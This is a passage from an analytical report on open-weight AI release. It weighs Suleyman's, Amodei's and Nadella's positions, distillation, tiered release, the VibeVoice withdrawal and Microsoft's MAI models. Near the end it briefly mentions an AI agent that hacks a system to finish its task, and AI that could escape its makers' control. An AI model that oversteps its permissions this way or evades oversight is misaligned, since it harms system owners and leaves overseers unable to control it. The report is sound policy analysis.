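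Suleyman objected to distillation on grounds of quality. Semafor's reporter explains that the big laboratories don't publish their training data, so a company that copies from their models can't know what those laboratories prioritised. The copy may do well at specific tasks but fall behind on general ones. Neither article reports him objecting that distillation spreads dangerous abilities. His position doesn't contradict the letter, since a company can consider a technique legitimate and still think it a bad way to build its own models.

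Amodei makes the proliferation argument instead. Distillation needs much less computing power than training from scratch, so it lets Chinese developers build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, containment can fail in a way that Suleyman's 2023 warnings about publishing weights did not cover, because a company that guards its weights perfectly can still pass on much of a model's ability through the answers it sells.

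The two objections are in tension, because if distilled models really are a dead end, they would spread less capability than Amodei fears. The evidence is mixed. Semafor's reporter inferred from Suleyman's view that the gap between closed and open models was even bigger than people thought. Kimi K3's release within weeks suggested otherwise, though it isn't established how much Moonshot relied on distillation. However, *How far behind are open models?* found open models roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Open models would show that pattern if they were better at familiar tests than at general work, though distillation is only one possible cause. Avoiding distillation hasn't given Microsoft a better model so far. According to The Decoder, independent benchmarks put its in-house models roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese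 open model.

### From release by default to legal limits

Mark Zuckerberg is the most prominent advocate of open release. In August 2026 he published a manifesto for an open-source approach as Meta released a new model for developers, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, also argues for open release, citing a broadcaster's speech models for the Māori language and an app that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves on a farmer's phone without a signal. "None of them asked permission," he writes. These examples are good reasons not to regulate open models as a single category, but they don't resolve what to do about a model that can write working attacks on a browser.

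In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose releasing models in tiers. Developers would assess each model against common standards before release, and most models would stay open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, as with medical databases restricted to approved users. Others could use it in a sandbox, an environment that doesn't give them the weights. The three accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

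The proposal addresses a weakness in how companies now decide whether a model is safe to release. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI deliberately trained the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the result was no more dangerous than other existing models. Petropoulos and colleagues call this standard a moving target, and within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. A common threshold would fix the standard, if people could agree on one. The tier for vetted researchers looks fragile, since Llama-1 leaked after Meta had offered it only to approved researchers. A sandbox would avoid that problem but would give researchers less to work with.

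Anthropic represents closed development at the frontier. Guillaume Princen, who runs its international business, said in October 2026 that open models carry more risk by definition (Constantin, 2026). Amodei makes the narrower claim that open models "potentially" present a higher risk, and he writes that testing should settle whether they do.

He also comes closest to asking for legal limits, since he wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Testing would limit release only if regulators could block a model that fails, and he doesn't specify in his post whether they could. Suleyman went further in 2023, when he proposed licences and takedown orders.

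Suleyman's own statements place him somewhere between tiered release and legal limits. Like Özcan and colleagues, he was content for weaker models to be open, but he relied more than they do on public authorities to stop the strongest. Those statements are now three years old, and his position may have changed. Newsquawk reports him saying that Microsoft is considering offering some of its internally developed models with open weights.

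### What American restraint can still achieve

In 2023 Suleyman expected open models to stay two to three years behind closed ones. The gap is now a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes each open model's benchmark score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323, while the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

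Most other measurements give a somewhat longer lag. Epoch AI uses its own index of general capability. Epoch AI's Alexander Barry examines hacking ability separately in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mozilla bases its estimate on the length of the tasks models can complete.

| Measurement | Lag of open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks, 3 December 2026 | 93 days for the best Chinese model, 177 for the best American one | Raschka |
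| General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so their real lead may be longer.

Most American companies now achieve very little by withholding their models' weights. If Amazon had kept Ergo private, anyone could still have downloaded a stronger Chinese model. Withholding weights does matter for the few companies whose models are ahead of the best open one, because it keeps open models roughly three to seven months behind. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5.2, that gap would disappear immediately.

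How much that delay helps depends on the field. Software companies can find and fix many security holes in six months if they have the stronger models first, and the table shows open models lagging most in hacking. A few months help much less against an engineered pandemic, which is awkward for Suleyman because that was his most alarming example.

American restraint doesn't bind developers in China, and Washington debated a ban but declined it, according to Mozilla's September edition.

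The remaining options target the Chinese developers or their government. Amodei wants tighter chip controls and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, either of which might lengthen the lag. But chip controls may also encourage open release, because a company that lacks the capacity to serve its own customers, as Moonshot did in July, has a good reason to let others host its model.

The alternative is an understanding with Beijing. Özcan and colleagues say the Chinese government might itself restrict open releases to protect its strategic interests. Amodei says testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. Kimi K3 adds urgency to one of the remedies Suleyman and Bremmer proposed in 2023, joint American and Chinese work on safety constraints for open-source software.

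## Microsoft's own models: which weights to release

When Microsoft wrote its open letter in July 2026, it had published the weights of many small models but not of any frontier model. Until recently it had no frontier model of its own. Its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence independently and capped the computing power it could use to train a model (Fortune, 2025). Microsoft was free to pursue it by November 2025, when Fortune reported this. Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. Microsoft's earlier releases are therefore weak evidence of what it would do with the kind of model he had warned about.

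### Phi and MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft's best-known open models are the Phi family of small language models. Microsoft Research, which is separate from Suleyman's division, released the first in 2023, before he joined the company. Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters, one two-hundredth as many as Kimi K3. Small models like these can run on an ordinary PC, as NBC San Diego noted in April 2025, while OpenAI's stronger systems needed server chips. Suleyman's warnings were about far larger models, so releasing Phi doesn't conflict with them.

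In 2025, Suleyman's own division published the weights of MAI-DS-R1, a large model it had made by modifying DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. According to the catalogue entry, Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, the Microsoft AI team took 110,000 safety examples from a public dataset and wrote about 350,000 more, in many languages, on topics where people had reported bias. The team had DeepSeek-R1 generate reasoning and answers for all of them, then trained the model further on the results. The new version answered most of the questions that the original had blocked. On the model's download page, Microsoft warned that R1's other limitations remained, including security ones.

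This release passes the test that Suleyman applied to Llama 2. DeepSeek had already published R1, so anyone could get its abilities, and Microsoft mostly added franker answers and some protection against harmful ones. It isn't clear whether Suleyman approved the release personally, but his team made the model.

According to OpenRouter's *MAI DS R1* page, no listed host has served the model since 12 December 2025. MAI-DS-R1 was still among Microsoft's open collections on Hugging Face in July 2026, so anyone with enough hardware could run it, whereas a closed model would have become unavailable when hosting ended.

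### VibeVoice: a release that Microsoft tried to take back

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft Research released VibeVoice, a speech model that turns a script into a long conversation between several speakers, such as a podcast. Eleven days later, Microsoft disabled the project's code repository because it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It didn't describe those uses, but impersonation is the obvious guess because the speech is realistic.

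In its first notice, which survives in a copy of the *VibeVoice* (2025) repository, Microsoft promised to keep the project offline "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Microsoft could not meet that condition, because other people already had the files. One of them uploaded the larger, seven-billion-parameter version to Hugging Face again. The accompanying description by Microsoft Research still listed safeguards such as an inaudible watermark and logs of requests to detect abuse, although Microsoft can log requests only on a service that it runs.

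The withdrawal was also partial. Microsoft later reworded the notice to say it had removed the text-to-speech code, and in December it published a smaller real-time model with ready-made voices. The original 1.5-billion-parameter version was still on Microsoft's own Hugging Face page in July 2026.

The episode supports Suleyman's claim that a developer can't recall a published model, and it happened at his own company, though outside his division. It fits less well with his focus on frontier models, because VibeVoice was tiny by 2025 standards and a rule based on size or general capability would have allowed its release.

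### The terms for the MAI models

Suleyman presented seven in-house models at Microsoft's developer conference in June 2026, including a reasoning model and others for code, images, transcription and speech. Customers use the reasoning model through Microsoft Foundry, the company's hosting service, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*. An anonymous blog post based on a VentureBeat interview, nextgengadgetsai's *Microsoft AI chief says company was “set free” from OpenAI* (2026), adds that developers can tune the weights of the June models on three outside platforms. If so, Microsoft has shared the weights with a few hosting companies, which isn't open release because the models stay on those companies' servers.

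Microsoft launched seven more models on 17 November and advertised them on price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) says MAI Code 2 delivers 96 percent of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for 5 percent of the price. Low cost is one of the main attractions of Chinese open models, and Microsoft can compete on it without publishing any weights.

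### The Nikkei interview and what followed

Suleyman discussed opening some MAI models in an interview that Nikkei Asia published on 30 July 2026, six days after the letter. The interviewer asked whether Microsoft could offer businesses an alternative to Chinese open-weight models that matched them on trust, price and performance. He said it was possible and that the company was thinking about it, according to *真慕了，微软高管琢磨：要不我们也学中国开放吧？* (2026), an account by the Chinese news site 观察者网. He also called Microsoft very pragmatic and said its main job was to give customers the best performance. The site presents this as his response to the letter, which would make these brief remarks his only known comment on it.

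He then turned to safety, arguing, according to 杨's *AI战略或将转向，报道：中国AI崛起下，微软考虑支持“开放权重”AI模型*, that precaution would soon matter more than ever and that developers must first show they can deliver safe models. He wanted the industry to agree on safeguards before deploying more capable systems, and he supported a proposal by Demis Hassabis, his DeepMind co-founder, for the American industry to regulate itself. Neither account reports him applying this argument to open weights, where agreeing on safeguards beforehand matters most because nobody can undo a release like VibeVoice.

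As of 5 December 2026, Microsoft doesn't appear to have published the weights of any model that Suleyman's division trained from scratch. The strongest evidence is from July. On 28 July, MAI-DS-R1 was the only MAI entry among Microsoft's open collections on Hugging Face, and on 30 July Nikkei described all the MAI models released so far as closed. No later release seems to have made the news, and Microsoft would have had good reason to announce one because it is trying to win customers from Chinese open models.

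### His safety statements that autumn

On 14 September, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026) invited public comment on a draft code of conduct for the company's models. In Fortune, Suleyman called for laboratories to disclose their models' capabilities to third parties, and he told Axios that people shouldn't build what they cannot align. 界面新闻's *微软AI首席执行官苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (2026) reports that on 22 November he backed OpenAI's call for more openness about progress in training and shared results for Microsoft's newest base model.

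Suleyman's remarks in the press are about building models and disclosing what they can do, but don't address whether to publish their weights. A laboratory could follow all of this advice and either release its weights or withhold them. Fine-tuning can also undo a code of conduct for models, so to cover open models, the code would need a separate rule about which weights Microsoft may publish.

The remark about alignment doesn't address the danger of misuse, which was the subject of his 2023 argument about the one person in 100 million. An aligned model does what its makers intend, and if they intend it to follow its user's instructions, it will help a terrorist who has a copy. His later statements are more about AI that escapes everybody's control. In December 2025 he had already promised to stop work on any system with "the potential to run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft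 Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025).

### Nadella's case for open models

Satya Nadella, Suleyman's boss, has been much clearer about wanting open models. On the All-In podcast in September 2026, he compared closed models to Microsoft's Windows and SQL Server, and open ones to their free competitors, Linux and MySQL. He said open models put real and welcome pressure on closed ones, according to 林 (2026), in *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型*. If model makers took all the profit, he argued, nobody could afford to build applications on their models. Hess (2026) reports in *Microsoft's Satya Nadella warns against AI profits being absorbed* that he made a similar point in June, when he warned against letting a handful of companies profit from AI.

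Nadella wants businesses to be able to replace any model they use. He proposed testing this by swapping out the underlying model. If the system's results collapse, the business is locked in. He also wants companies to put their own knowledge into weights that they control. This is a good argument for open models in general, and Suleyman could accept most of it, since he also worried about concentrated power.

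They differ more over what happens when something goes wrong. Nadella regards an AI agent that hacks a system to finish its task as buggy software. If a database loses customers' data, he says, the only choice is to stop it and fix the bug. He also wants independent testing and continuous monitoring of agents. Stopping a model to fix it is sensible when it runs as a service but isn't possible once its weights are public. Nadella also thinks the most important goal is to spread the technology widely, whereas Suleyman's book is largely a warning about how far it will spread.

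Microsoft hasn't said publicly who would make the final decision to release an MAI model's weights. Suleyman runs the division, but Nadella runs the company, and Microsoft's rules for models are company-wide. Microsoft rewrote those rules and strengthened its pre-release reviews, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*. A future release might therefore reflect Microsoft's policy more than Suleyman's own views.

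### Did Suleyman change his mind?

The main evidence that Suleyman has changed his mind about open release is the Nikkei interview. In 2023 he agreed that governments should restrict open release before stronger models arrived, and in 2026 he was considering it himself for some of Microsoft's models. But he hasn't withdrawn his earlier warnings, and no release has followed. He does seem to have changed his mind about superintelligence. He told Rob Wiblin in 2023 that the obsession with it was a distraction, but he now leads a team trying to build it and talks about the risk of losing control.

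Another possibility is that he only ever objected to models above some level of capability. This fits his approval of Llama 2, the release of MAI-DS-R1 and the word "some". It also fits his preference in April 2025 for building models three to six months behind the frontier, which is about how far behind the best open models are now. Publishing a model like that would add little to what people can already download.

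The model that tests this reading is MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft announced on 15 October 2026. Suleyman told staff that it was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the computing power to train, according to 凤凰网科技's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026). It has 2.8 trillion parameters, like Kimi K3, and uses 80 billion of them at a time. If Microsoft trained it on 40 trillion tokens (a guess), the usual rule of thumb gives:

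6 × 80 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations

That is about as much as GPT-4 took. In 2023 Suleyman was worried about models at least a hundred times larger than those of the day. MAI-Base-2 is far below that scale on this measure, so releasing its weights would not contradict that part of his warning. But he also proposed judging models by what they accomplish, and by that standard a finished model built on MAI-Base-2 might well be too capable. A weakness of the reading is that it is consistent with almost any decision he makes, because he never said where the line was.

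The commercial explanation has the most direct evidence. When Nikkei asked him about Chinese competition, he talked about customers. In June he had told Bloomberg that Microsoft wanted to "reduce and ultimately eliminate" what it pays Anthropic, as The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays* reports. Microsoft also earns money by hosting open models, and was already offering OpenAI's gpt-oss on its cloud a year before the letter.

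Microsoft's position has changed more visibly than Suleyman's. In October 2023 it supported a coordinated global licensing regime for frontier models, according to AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, and by July 2026 it was leading a campaign against premature restrictions. These positions are compatible, but the emphasis is very different. Suleyman's statements suited his employer in both 2023 and 2026. But commercial interest doesn't clearly favour opening the MAI models. Microsoft has spent heavily on them, and opening them would also give them to rival cloud companies, which may be why it hasn't done so.

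The most plausible account combines the last two. Suleyman probably still thinks that some models are too dangerous to publish, while commercial interest explains why he began to consider opening the others in July 2026. An outright change of mind has the least support. Microsoft's future decisions could separate the three:

| What might happen | Changed his mind | Always had a threshold | Commercial interest |
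|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft opens a small speech or image model | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Microsoft opens a model well ahead of every other open model | Fits | Fits only if he explains why it is below the line | Fits if it brings in customers |
| Suleyman blocks a profitable release on safety grounds | Doesn't fit | Fits well | Doesn't fit |
| Suleyman publishes a capability limit and keeps to it | Fits poorly | Fits well | Fits only if the limit costs nothing |
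| Chinese models lose their American customers and Microsoft drops the idea | Doesn't fit | Doesn't explain it | Fits well |

MAI Cyber 2 Flash, one of the November models, would be especially informative. Microsoft built it to defend software, and it beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2 percent of the cost per task. Publishing its weights would help defenders, but it would also help attackers looking for a cheap way to find vulnerabilities.
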